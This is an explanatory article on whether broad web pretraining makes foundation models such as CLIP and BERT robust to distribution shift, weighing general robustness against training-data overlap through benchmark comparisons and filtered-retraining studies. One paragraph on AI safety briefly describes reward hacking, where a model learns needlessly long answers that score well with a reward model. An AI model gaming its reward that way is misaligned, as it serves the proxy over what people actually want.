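# Whether broad pretraining makes foundation models robust to distribution shift

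## What pretraining, distribution shift and robustness mean

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data, usually text or images from the web, and then adapt or prompt for many tasks. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Most machine-learning models lose accuracy under such a shift, and the less accuracy a model loses, the more robust it is. Foundation models often lose less than earlier models, and researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that models learn features and rules from broad pretraining that carry over to new conditions. The other is that web-scale data already include the supposedly new conditions, so the shift is small for these models.

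*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test of whether classifiers trained on photographs can recognise the same kinds of objects in drawings. The test set contains 50,000 black-and-white drawings, 50 for each of the 1,000 object categories in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet, an early deep network, got 12% of them right. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reported 60.2% for CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned images from the web.

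CLIP is also much more accurate than AlexNet on photographs, so the comparison exaggerates CLIP's robustness. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) make a fairer comparison in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They estimate that an ImageNet-trained classifier with about 68% accuracy on ImageNet photographs would get roughly 14% on the sketches. They trained a CLIP model mostly on web images that had nearly the same accuracy on photographs, and it got 50% on the sketches.

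This large gap may exist because CLIP's training data included sketches, rather than because CLIP is more robust than the older classifiers. Wang and colleagues collected their drawings by searching Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each category's name, so the test images came from the web, as do the training images of models like CLIP. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the test sketches (about 1,550) in LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, but of only 0.04% (about 20) in ImageNet's training photographs. The web also holds many other drawings of dogs, guitars and parachutes.

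### Distributions, support and kinds of shift

Write P for the training distribution and Q for the test distribution. Each gives a probability to every pair (x, y) of an input and its correct output, here an image and the name of the object in it. The risk R of a model f is its average error under one of these distributions. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, splits the risk in use into two parts:

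R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ(f)

Standard learning theory deals with R_P, which developers can estimate from held-out training data. Δ is the increase in risk when moving from P to Q, and held-out training data provide no direct information about it.

Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, call test data in distribution when P and Q are equal and out of distribution when they differ at all. Taken strictly, this definition makes nearly all test data out of distribution, since no two hospitals, cameras or years produce identical data. The label is informative only if we also say how the data differ, which is harder to specify for language models because their inputs can be almost any text.

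A more useful distinction depends on support, the set of inputs that a distribution can produce with non-negligible probability. Suppose the training set includes a few photographs taken at night and the test set contains only night photographs. The proportions have changed a lot, but the training set still has labeled examples of the kind of input being tested. If the training set has no night photographs, the test inputs lie outside its support, and the model's predictions depend on its assumptions and what it learned from other data. The definition requires non-negligible probability because a few stray examples don't make a domain familiar. ImageNet's training set, for example, evidently includes a handful of drawings, but too few to make drawings a familiar domain for a model trained on it.

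Shifts also differ in what stays fixed. Under covariate shift, the inputs change, so P(x) is not Q(x), but the rule that connects inputs to outputs, P(y|x), stays the same. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a model trained on dogs in front of grass and then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. Under label shift, some answers become more or less common, but the inputs for each answer look the same as before. This happens when a diagnostic model is moved from a general practice to a specialist clinic where far more patients have the disease. Under concept shift, the rule itself changes. For example, a model that predicts electricity demand from the hour, temperature and humidity will become inaccurate once enough households have solar panels, because demand will be different at the same hour in the same weather.

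ImageNet-Sketch is close to a pure case of covariate shift. A drawing of a magpie is still a magpie, and the set keeps ImageNet's categories and the balance between them. This kind of shift can still hurt a model that relied on a shortcut to get the right answers in training. Wang and colleagues use the example of tortoises and sea turtles. People photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so a classifier can do well by using the background instead of the shell and feet, but this shortcut fails when a tortoise is in water. Zhao adds the most important point for pretraining, which is that if a shortcut works equally well everywhere in the training data, nothing in the data reveals that it is a shortcut. Only variation can reveal it, such as images of tortoises in cartoons, in tanks and on white backgrounds, which make the shell a more reliable clue than the background.

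### How developers train and use these models

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training sequence. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data, most of which people have not labeled for the purpose. A language model, for instance, learns to predict the next piece of text. Post-training then shapes the model's behavior using examples of instructions carried out well, people's preferences between answers, or reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a reward for good outputs. Fine-tuning is further training on data for a narrower task, such as reading chest X-rays.

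A user can also skip fine-tuning and apply the model zero-shot, that is, without giving it any examples from the task's own training set. The pretraining data may still contain similar examples, and a set of several hundred million web images probably does.

CLIP can do zero-shot classification, which means sorting images into categories without being given labelled examples of them. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million pairs of images and accompanying texts by searching for about 500,000 words and phrases, with up to 20,000 pairs for each. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for texts, that each turn their input into a vector (a list of numbers). In each training step, the networks process a batch of N = 32,768 pairs. Training raises the similarity between the vectors of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N mismatched ones. To classify a new image, the user writes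 a short caption for each category, such as "a photo of a magpie", and CLIP picks the caption whose vector is closest to the image's.

*Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out that OpenAI did not publish the 400 million pairs, so outsiders have to rely on the company's own account of what they contain. LAION-400M is a public collection of roughly the same size, also made of images and texts from the web. It is important to the argument because researchers can search it, delete parts of it, and train their own copies of CLIP on what is left.

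The tests on which most of the image evidence rests are variants of ImageNet, whose own training set has 1.28 million photographs:

- ImageNetV2 has new photographs, which its makers gathered by following ImageNet's original procedure closely. Many researchers treat it as in distribution.
- ImageNet-Sketch has the black-and-white drawings.
- ImageNet-R has renditions of the objects, such as art and cartoons.
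- ImageNet-A has images that its makers selected because a standard ImageNet-trained network found them difficult.
- ObjectNet has objects in unusual positions and from unusual camera angles. It is newer than CLIP's training data, so CLIP cannot have trained on copies of it.
- ImageNet-C has existing ImageNet images with artificial corruptions.

ImageNet-C consists of synthetically altered versions of existing images, whereas the other datasets on the list contain newly collected images, which researchers call natural shifts. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that ImageNet-trained classifiers typically lose more than half of their accuracy on natural shifts, while zero-shot CLIP models lose much less. But *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP did no better than comparable ImageNet models on ImageNet-C. So it makes little sense to call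 a model robust without specifying the kind of shift. Because models that are more accurate on ordinary data tend to be more accurate on shifted data too, researchers also measure effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's score on ordinary data would predict.

### The two explanations and what they predict

The first explanation, general robustness, is that variety in the pretraining data keeps a model from relying on shortcuts. A model trained to match captions to photographs, paintings, diagrams and product shots of the same object would learn to rely on what those images have in common, which would also be present in styles it wasn't trained on. Radford and colleagues give a related reason for expecting CLIP to be robust, which is that a model not trained on ImageNet cannot exploit the peculiarities of ImageNet. They concede in a footnote that it can still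 exploit any shortcut that holds in both its pretraining data and the test data.

The rival view is that sketches are ordinary data for a model trained on the web. They were called "out of distribution" relative to ImageNet, and people kept using the phrase after the training set changed. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-duplicates of 2.67% of ImageNet's validation photographs in ImageNet's training set, but of only 0.14% in LAION-400M. By this measure, the photographs are closer than the sketches to ImageNet's training data but further from LAION's.

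Radford and colleagues, who developed CLIP, come close to the view that broad pretraining expands what counts as in-distribution rather than making models robust to shift. They write that CLIP's strong result on ImageNet-R probably reflects the amount of creative content in its training data. They also say that CLIP does little about the brittleness of deep learning, and that they instead hoped a large enough dataset would make everything "effectively in-distribution". This failed on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. Zero-shot CLIP classified 88% of them correctly, while logistic regression on the raw pixels, a very simple classifier, got 92.5%. When Radford and colleagues searched the pretraining data, they found almost no images that looked like MNIST's.

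This is good evidence that coverage matters, but only part of the model failed. The same paper reports that a simple linear classifier on CLIP's image features, fitted to MNIST's own training examples, reached 99.2%, so the features did carry over to the unfamiliar digits. CLIP failed to link those features to the right caption. One part of a model can be robust when another isn't, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show this.

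Both sides can agree that the data are responsible for the robustness. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, trained CLIP models on ImageNet images with captions and found them no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same images, so learning from language is not enough. The dispute is over whether web data make models robust because they are varied or because they overlap with the test data.

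Researchers can test that dispute by removing sketches from the web data, retraining the model from scratch, and measuring its accuracy on sketches. Accuracy should hold if pretraining gives general robustness, but should fall towards the 14% or so expected of a classifier trained on ImageNet if pretraining has only brought sketches into the training distribution. The same test applies to any other domain that researchers can remove from the data.

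This is difficult to carry out. Removing copies of the test images addresses sample contamination, which the evidence suggests is a small part of the problem. Across 35 datasets, Radford and colleagues found a median overlap of 2.2% with CLIP's training data, and the overlap rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1%. The suspicion about sketches concerns domain contamination, the presence of other images in the same style in the training data. Removing those requires deciding what counts as a sketch. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ask whether to include tattoos, or a small drawing on a mug in an otherwise ordinary photograph, and they doubt that the images in ImageNet-A form a separable domain.

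A result may also fall between the two explanations. If researchers delete every sketch of a dog from the training data but leave the sketches of cats and the photographs of dogs, a model that then recognises a sketched dog has combined a familiar style with a familiar object. This is generalisation, but a weaker form than coping with an entirely new style, and it is consistent with both explanations.

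If a model's training data cover everything a user will submit, the user doesn't need it to work on anything else, and it doesn't matter why CLIP recognises sketches. This is true of many uses. Someone who sorts web images with a model trained on web images can check a few hundred of the results and then rely on the model. The reason matters more when the user can't say in advance what the inputs will be. Pretraining mixtures are usually opaque, as Zhao notes, so it is hard to tell which conditions they cover. The gaps also aren't always where a person would expect them. CLIP does poorly on handwritten digits, for example, even though they are very ordinary images.

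Uncertainty about the edge of the training distribution also makes the question important for AI safety. Yang and colleagues define a reliable model as one that performs its intended functions accurately and consistently even in difficult conditions, including distribution shift. The methods that developers use to make models behave well also involve training on some distribution. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the main model to score well with it. Zhao describes how the main model's answers can drift away from the ones that people compared as training proceeds, so that the reward model has to extrapolate. If people tended to prefer detailed answers, the main model may learn to produce needlessly long ones that score well. Developers can catch this failure by reading the output,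 but they cannot do the same for situations that come up only after release. If pretraining gives general robustness, good behaviour in testing is some evidence of good behaviour in those unfamiliar conditions, but if pretraining has only widened the range of conditions that the training data cover, the tests are evidence only about conditions within that range.

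## Comparing pretrained models with models trained from scratch

The simplest way to look for a robustness benefit is to test many models, some with broad pretraining and some without, on the same shifted data. Most of the early evidence comes from such comparisons because they require neither access to the pretraining data nor expensive retraining.

### Language models on unfamiliar text

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared thirteen language models on seven datasets. They trained each model on one kind of text and tested it on both that kind and another.

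| Dataset | Task | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Is a film review positive? | From critics' short remarks to IMDb reviews |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | From the public's long reviews to SST-2 |
| Yelp | Is a restaurant review positive? | Between four cuisines |
| Amazon | How many stars did the reviewer give? | Between types of product |
| STS-B | How similar in meaning are two sentences? | Between sources of news or captions |
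| ReCoRD | Answer a question about a news article | Between CNN and the Daily Mail |
| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | From telephone calls to letters or face-to-face talk |

The simplest of the older models, a bag of words, represents a text by the words it contains, regardless of their order. The others start from word vectors, fixed lists of numbers that represent each word's meaning, and combine them by averaging or with a small neural network such as an LSTM, which processes the words in order. The newer models, BERT and relatives such as RoBERTa, are transformers, neural networks that represent each word based on the words around it. Their developers pretrained the whole network on general text, and Hendrycks and colleagues then fine-tuned it on the same task data they used to train the older models.

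The table below shows some of the results, with scores on familiar text first and unfamiliar text second. Scores are the percentage correct, except in the two sentence-similarity rows, where they are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Trained on → tested on | LSTM (word2vec vectors) | BERT Base | BERT Large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb → SST-2 | 89.9 → 63.7 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
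| SST-2 → IMDb | 87.5 → 78.0 | 91.9 → 87.5 | 93.6 → 88.3 | 95.6 → 92.8 |
| Image captions → video captions | 75.7 → 38.3 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 92.8 → 90.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| Headlines → news sentences | 66.2 → −1.9 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 88.3 → 63.6 | 91.3 → 75.5 |
| American → Chinese restaurants | 88.0 → 87.2 | 90.8 → 91.0 | 91.0 → 90.6 | 93.0 → 90.8 |

The pretrained models usually lost much less accuracy under distribution shift. They were also more accurate on familiar text, but that doesn't fully explain the smaller losses. An LSTM with GloVe word vectors got 91.3% on IMDb, almost the same as BERT Base, but only 79.9% on SST-2, where BERT Base got 87.6%.

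How much pretraining helps depends on the shift. The older models lost little performance on the restaurant reviews, so pretraining could not help much, and RoBERTa lost more than the LSTM. The shift from reviews of baby clothes to reviews of music was much harder, and BERT Base did poorly on it despite its pretraining. Some drops also reflect a difference in difficulty between the two test sets. Every model trained on the Daily Mail did at least as well on CNN articles, the out-of-distribution test, as on Daily Mail articles.

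Larger models were not reliably more robust. When trained on headlines and tested on news sentences, BERT Large lost 24.7 points and BERT Base only 17.1. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more data than BERT, lost 15.8. Hendrycks and colleagues take this and similar results as evidence that larger and more diverse pretraining data can help. The amount of text can't be the full explanation, because GloVe's word vectors were trained on about 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and BERT was pretrained on about 3 billion. The older models were therefore not trained entirely from scratch, since they used pretrained word vectors, but they had no pretrained network to combine them.

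The same study tested whether models could detect texts unlike their training data. A classifier that is less confident about such texts can flag them for a person to check. If it has to catch 95% of them, a random detector would also wrongly flag 95% of the ordinary texts. The LSTM with word2vec vectors wrongly flagged 92% on average, barely better than chance, while BERT Large flagged 31% and RoBERTa 43%. RoBERTa did worse than BERT Large despite being pretrained on more data, and even BERT Large did poorly, since a person would have to check almost a third of the ordinary reviews.

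These results fit both explanations for robustness. BERT may have learned about language in a way that carries over from long reviews to short ones, or its pretraining data may have included plenty of text like both. Hendrycks and colleagues did not search the data for such text.

### Noisy labels

In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) found that LSTMs were more robust than transformers to incorrect training labels, which looks like the opposite conclusion. They trained ten of the same kinds of model on the two film-review datasets after flipping some of the training labels, so that some positive reviews were marked as negative and the reverse. The test labels stayed correct. They measured robustness by how much accuracy changed as the share of flipped labels rose.

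In their summary, the transformers fall from 94.3% with clean labels to 80.4% with 30% of labels flipped, while the LSTMs fall from 86.3% to 82.9%. But the two transformer figures do not seem to describe the same models. In the model-by-model results, 94.3% is the average of BERT Large and RoBERTa, while 80.4% is the score of BERT Base alone. With 30% of labels flipped, BERT Large still scored 88.0% and RoBERTa 88.7%, better than any of the older models. The steadiest model, which simply added up word2vec vectors, only went from 80.8% to 80.5%, but someone who expected noisy labels would still do better with RoBERTa.

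Mishra and colleagues studied flipped labels, which corrupt what a model learns during fine-tuning, rather than distribution shift, which changes the data it meets afterwards. A model could cope well with one and badly with the other. Their study does show that "robust" needs a definition, since a model can be the most accurate under bad conditions and still come near the bottom when models are ranked by how much their accuracy changes.

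### Accuracy on the line

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of the same difficulty. Suppose model A gets 80% on ordinary images and 75% on shifted ones, while model B gets 90% and 76%. B ranks slightly higher by accuracy on the shifted images, but A ranks higher by the size of the drop, which is 5 points for A and 14 for B. Neither ranking accounts for the accuracy we should have expected from each model on the shifted images.

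We can often predict a model's accuracy under distribution shift very well from its accuracy on the original test set. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that accuracy on ImageNet almost perfectly predicted accuracy on the new photographs in ImageNetV2. If we plot the two accuracies against each other, with both axes stretched as described below, the ordinary models lie close to a straight line. The line runs below the diagonal, so nearly every model is less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet.

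In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in a much wider study of over 3,000 trained models. They compared the accuracy of 1,060 models on the original test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and on a newly collected version, CIFAR-10.2. The line fitted to the two accuracies had an R² of 0.997, where 1 would mean the line predicts every model perfectly. For satellite images from later years, the R² was 0.984. Old methods such as nearest neighbors, which labels an image by finding the most similar training images, fell on the same line as modern networks. Changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more data of the same kind moved it along the line but not off it.

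Effective robustness compares a model with this line. For a model f, where ID is the reference data and OOD the shifted data, it is:

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − expit(w · logit(acc_ID(f)) + b)

Here logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), and its inverse is expit(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The logit turns an accuracy into the logarithm of its odds, so 80% becomes ln 4 and 90% becomes ln 9. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain, and makes the trend much closer to a straight line. The slope w and intercept b come from fitting that line to baseline models, which are ordinary models not claimed to be especially robust.

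Suppose the baseline models gave w = 1 and b = −0.8 (values chosen only for illustration). For model A, logit(0.80) is 1.386. Subtracting 0.8 leaves 0.586, which expit converts to an expected accuracy of 64.3%. A's actual accuracy is 75%, so its effective robustness is +10.7 points. For model B, logit(0.90) is 2.197 and the expected accuracy is 80.2%. Its effective robustness is −4.2 points, meaning it does worse on shifted images than a typical model of its quality would.

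A model can gain effective robustness by getting worse on ordinary data, because the line then predicts lower accuracy under the shift. Taori and colleagues found this in models trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image. On a test of consistency between neighboring video frames, these models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness but were 8.5 points less accurate under the shift than the same networks without that training. So they recommend also checking whether accuracy on the shifted data went up.

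The linear trend between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data also fails for some shifts. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on breast tissue images from familiar hospitals got anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Effective robustness means little there because there is no reliable expected accuracy to compare with. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the trend can even reverse. When training labels are noisy and the inputs contain many irrelevant features, models that do better on familiar data can do worse on shifted data. Roughly, a model can fit the wrong labels by memorizing irrelevant details, and those details may differ after the shift.

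### Leaving the line with more data

Most attempts to raise models above the line failed. Taori and colleagues tested 86 models built with some technique for robustness, such as training on distorted images, and found little or no benefit on natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, but this didn't help consistently. One network trained on a billion Instagram images gained about 1.5 points of effective robustness, while another trained on 300 million images collected by Google had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

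The benefit was far larger on some tests than on others. On ImageNet-R, which includes art and cartoons, models with extra training data gained up to 29.1 points. Taori and colleagues also trained models on subsets of ImageNet, from a half to a thirty-second of its size, and found that the amount of data made no difference to effective robustness on ImageNetV2. These results suggest that the kind of data matters more than the quantity, although this might change at a scale much larger than these subsets.

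Pretraining doesn't always change the relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and satellite images, Miller and colleagues found that models pretrained on ImageNet followed the same linear trend as models trained from scratch. On photographs from wildlife cameras, the pretrained models followed a clearly different trend.

CLIP's results were much stronger. Its developers compared their best zero-shot model with ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet. The two models have the same accuracy on ImageNet, so the line predicts the same accuracy for both under distribution shift, and any gap between them there is roughly a difference in effective robustness.

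| Test set | ResNet-101 (%) | Zero-shot CLIP (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | +51.2 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | +35.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | +74.4 |

The 74-point gap on ImageNet-A is the largest in this table and the least trustworthy. ImageNet-A contains only images that a ResNet-50 got wrong, and ResNet-101 is a deeper version of the same design, so it was bound to do badly. Taori and colleagues had already shown that models less accurate than ResNet-50 score near chance on ImageNet-A, and that above that level each extra point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Much of the gap may therefore come from how the test images were chosen.

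The other gaps don't have this problem, and they are still far larger than the one or two points that earlier models had gained on ImageNetV2. CLIP's advantage is also smallest on ImageNetV2, whose photographs are the most like ImageNet's. The pattern doesn't depend on OpenAI's private dataset either. *Interpreting CLIP* compares zero-shot models pretrained on six collections, including LAION-400M, and all the models were more robust to these shifts than standard ImageNet classifiers.

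### Choosing the reference data

These calculations treat ImageNet as the ordinary data and everything else as the shift. That is reasonable for ResNet-101, which was trained on ImageNet, but CLIP was not, so the ImageNet test is already a kind of shift for CLIP. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) examines the effect of choosing a different reference dataset.

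They compared standard ImageNet classifiers with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned images. For the second reference, they held out some of the YFCC images and labeled them automatically by matching words in the captions with ImageNet's categories. They then plotted the same models on two graphs, with accuracy on ImageNetV2, the shifted data, on the vertical axis. The YFCC models mostly lay above the ImageNet models and looked more robust when the horizontal axis showed ImageNet accuracy. The ImageNet models mostly lay above the YFCC models when it showed YFCC accuracy.

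A model does best on data like its own training data, so the ImageNet test understates how good a model trained on YFCC is. Its low score there leads to a low expectation for its accuracy on shifted data, which the model then beats. Models trained on ImageNet benefit in the same way when the reference test comes from YFCC.

Shi and colleagues therefore predict shifted accuracy from both references at once. If x is a model's accuracy on the first and y its accuracy on the second, the expected accuracy becomes:

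β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b)

The line is now a plane, and effective robustness is the model's height above it. They fitted the plane to models trained on each dataset alone and on mixtures of the two, and most of the differences shrank:

| Models | Shifted test | One reference | Two references |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet models | CIFAR-10.2 | +3.91 | +0.56 |
| YFCC models | Average of four ImageNet variants | +2.59 | +0.77 |
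| LAION models | Average of four ImageNet variants | +5.96 | 0.00 |
| LAION models | ImageNet-R | +9.48 | −0.65 |

The single reference is CIFAR-10 in the first row and ImageNet in the others. The plane also fits much better than the line. Among ImageNet models, LAION models and mixtures of the two, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation on ImageNet-R, while the two references together explained 98%. Adding a second predictor can never worsen the fit on the models used to fit it, but the improvement mostly carried over to other models. For larger CLIP models that other researchers had trained on LAION, adding the second reference changed the apparent gain on sketches from 38.9 points to −1.3. The gain on ImageNet-R fell from 39.8 points to 7.5, so some of the advantage remained on that dataset.

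Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no more effective robustness than standard classifiers. The reversal shows that a single reference can mislead, which weakens any claim based on the size of the gaps in CLIP's table. The near-zero figures are harder to interpret. A model's accuracy on LAION images depends heavily on whether it trained on LAION. If that training made models generally robust, their LAION accuracy and their robustness would rise together, and the plane would already predict the gain. So we would see a result of zero if web data merely included the test conditions, but we might also see it if web data taught something more general.

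The correction removes a reason to expect CLIP to have the same advantage on kinds of images that are rare on the web, though it does not lower CLIP's accuracy.

*Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) tested models adapted with only a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of labeled images. CLIP was generally more robust on the ImageNet variants, but on wildlife-camera photographs and tissue slides it could do worse than models pretrained on ImageNet alone. In one comparison between models with the same architecture, DINO, which learns from ImageNet's photographs without using their labels, did better than CLIP on both the familiar and the shifted data. Pretraining on hundreds of millions of captioned web images evidently did not give CLIP an advantage on every kind of picture.

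### Data, size and architecture vary together

CLIP and ResNet-101 have equal accuracy on ImageNet, but they differ in several ways that could contribute to the gap in robustness, alone or in combination. CLIP trained on about 300 times as many images, and it learned from captions instead of a fixed list of labels. The networks also have different designs, and only ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet photographs. BERT and the LSTM are just as hard to compare, because BERT's network is pretrained and also has a different architecture.

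The larger studies make some of these explanations less likely. If architecture alone produced robustness, Miller and colleagues should have found some designs well above the line on the shifts where it holds, but they did not. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues found that learning from language is not enough, which also counts against CLIP's training method as the sole cause. But a factor that has no effect by itself may still matter when combined with another. For example, a large network might need varied data before its size helps.

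Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, tried to vary pretraining data and model size separately in language models. They used 14 datasets across three tasks: classifying sentiment, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and finding the answer to a question in a passage. To study pretraining data, they compared, at equal in-distribution accuracy, versions of RoBERTa pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens. Pretraining on more data improved average robustness for sentiment and sentence inference but made no significant difference for question answering. To study size, they compared five versions of BERT with 2 to 24 layers. Larger models were more robust on average for sentiment, but hardly more robust for the other two tasks.

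Some results differed from the averages, in both directions. More pretraining made no difference to the question-answering average, but it helped when models trained on questions about Wikipedia articles were tested on biomedical ones. Larger models had lower effective robustness when they were trained on single sentences from SST-2 and tested on whole IMDb reviews. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in length. The larger models were better on short texts but no better at generalizing to long ones, so their performance on the reviews fell further below what their SST-2 performance predicted.

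This is better evidence than a comparison between BERT and an LSTM, because the amount of pretraining text is the main thing that changes. It makes it look unlikely that pretraining produces a general robustness that grows steadily with more text, at least at this scale. But a billion tokens of web text also contain more kinds of writing than 10 million do, probably including more that resembles the tests, and nobody checked whether the benefit remains when that text is removed.

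The models in these comparisons date from 2023 or earlier, and the same methods are harder to apply to the commercial models that people use now. The two-reference method requires knowing what every model was trained on, as Shi and colleagues point out, and developers often keep this private. A fair reference is also hard to find for a model trained on much of the web. Hendrycks and colleagues trained their LSTM on IMDb reviews and not on SST-2, so SST-2 was unfamiliar data for it, but a current language model has probably been trained on much of both.

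## Retraining on filtered web data

Web data may make models more robust because the data are varied or because they overlap with the tests. Comparing finished models cannot separate these explanations, so researchers have retrained CLIP on altered data in a series of experiments, each addressing a question the previous one left open.

### Narrowing the cause to the training images

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the captions used to name categories at test time, and the contrastive loss, which is the training objective that pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart.

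To test whether captions alone make a model robust, they compared models trained on captions with models trained on category labels for the same images. Many of ImageNet's photographs come from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. They found that captions alone did not make the models robust. Some of the caption models started with OpenAI's text network, which had already learned from 400 million captions, and this raised their accuracy but not their effective robustness.

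In the opposite test, Fang and colleagues kept the web images and removed most of the language. They took a network trained on the YFCC-15M images without captions and fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet category. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, while a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models were about equally robust for their accuracy, although the fine-tuned one had no language model.

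The wording of the test captions made no real difference either. Across more than a hundred variations in wording, any gain in effective robustness came from lower accuracy on ordinary images. Models trained on ImageNet photographs with several contrastive losses also showed little or no effective robustness.

The evidence against dataset size as an explanation is weaker. Fang and colleagues did not vary size themselves but relied on the earlier tests with random subsets. Those tests used datasets far smaller than CLIP's, so they don't show what happens at 400 million images.

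The remaining explanation is the kind of images in the training data. Fang and colleagues credit the greater diversity of web images, but their experiments compare one collection with another without varying diversity separately. YFCC's images could help because they are varied, or because more of them resemble the test images.

### Removing the images closest to the test

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the second possibility in their 2023 study by making LAION as unlike the test sketches as ImageNet is. The procedure had five steps:

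1. They removed duplicates and very similar images from LAION-400M, which left 199 million images and hardly changed CLIP's accuracy. They then added ImageNet's training photographs.
2. They used an existing CLIP model to turn each image into a vector, and measured the similarity of two images by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction.
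3. For each test sketch tᵢ, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and recorded the similarity, sᵢ.
4. They deleted every web image whose similarity to tᵢ was greater than sᵢ.
5. They trained a new CLIP model from scratch on what was left.

Suppose a test sketch of a magpie has a similarity of 0.6 to its closest ImageNet image. Step 4 deletes every web image whose similarity to the sketch is above 0.6, including any copy of the sketch and probably many other drawings of magpies. After this is done for every test sketch, no remaining web image is closer to a sketch than that sketch's closest ImageNet image.

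There was reason to expect a large effect. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognized up to 69% of the sketches that had near-copies in its training data, but only 35% of those whose closest training images were least similar. However, this correlation may have another cause, since sketches that resemble nothing on the web may just be odd and hard to recognize.

Filtering had a small effect on accuracy. Deleting 8.3 million images lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.21% to 44.78%. Accuracy on ImageNet's photographs stayed almost the same, so CLIP kept about 31 points of its 36-point advantage over the 14% expected of an ImageNet-trained classifier. A similar deletion of 5.7 million images lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R, the set of art and cartoons, from 72.9% to 69.48%. The photographic test sets each had at most 377,340 close matches to delete, and accuracy on them hardly changed.

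Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches are not the main source of CLIP's performance, and suggested that CLIP learns more general features because its training data is large and diverse. Their experiment rules out sample contamination as the main cause, but not domain contamination. They pointed out that for a test sketch of a dog, they had removed sketches of dogs but left sketches of other animals and objects.

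Text has a similar problem, because deleting exact copies of a test item does not guarantee that the model has never learned its content. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that a language model can sometimes complete a passage word for word even after researchers have removed that passage from its training data.

### Removing the whole domain

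Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) tried to build a web-scale training set with no sketches, paintings, clip art or similar pictures, which they grouped together as renditions.

Filtering the data required a classifier that could tell renditions from photographs. One researcher labeled 19,000 random LAION images by hand, mainly by texture. An image with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, and one with flat or simplified texture counted as a rendition. A third label, ambiguous, covered mixtures and doubtful cases, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible arm. Two other researchers relabeled 3,000 of the images, and the majority label matched the original on 93% of them.

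The team trained several classifiers on 13,000 of the labeled images and used the rest to choose and test them. They chose one classifier for photographs and another for renditions, and set both so that 98% of their selections from a validation set were correct. Because this setting was so strict, the photograph classifier found only 41% of the natural images in the validation set, but it still selected 57 million images for LAION-Natural from the deduplicated LAION collection. The rendition classifier selected 16 million for LAION-Rendition. On separate test images, 95% of the photograph classifier's selections were correct, so LAION-Natural probably still contains some images that are not clean photographs.

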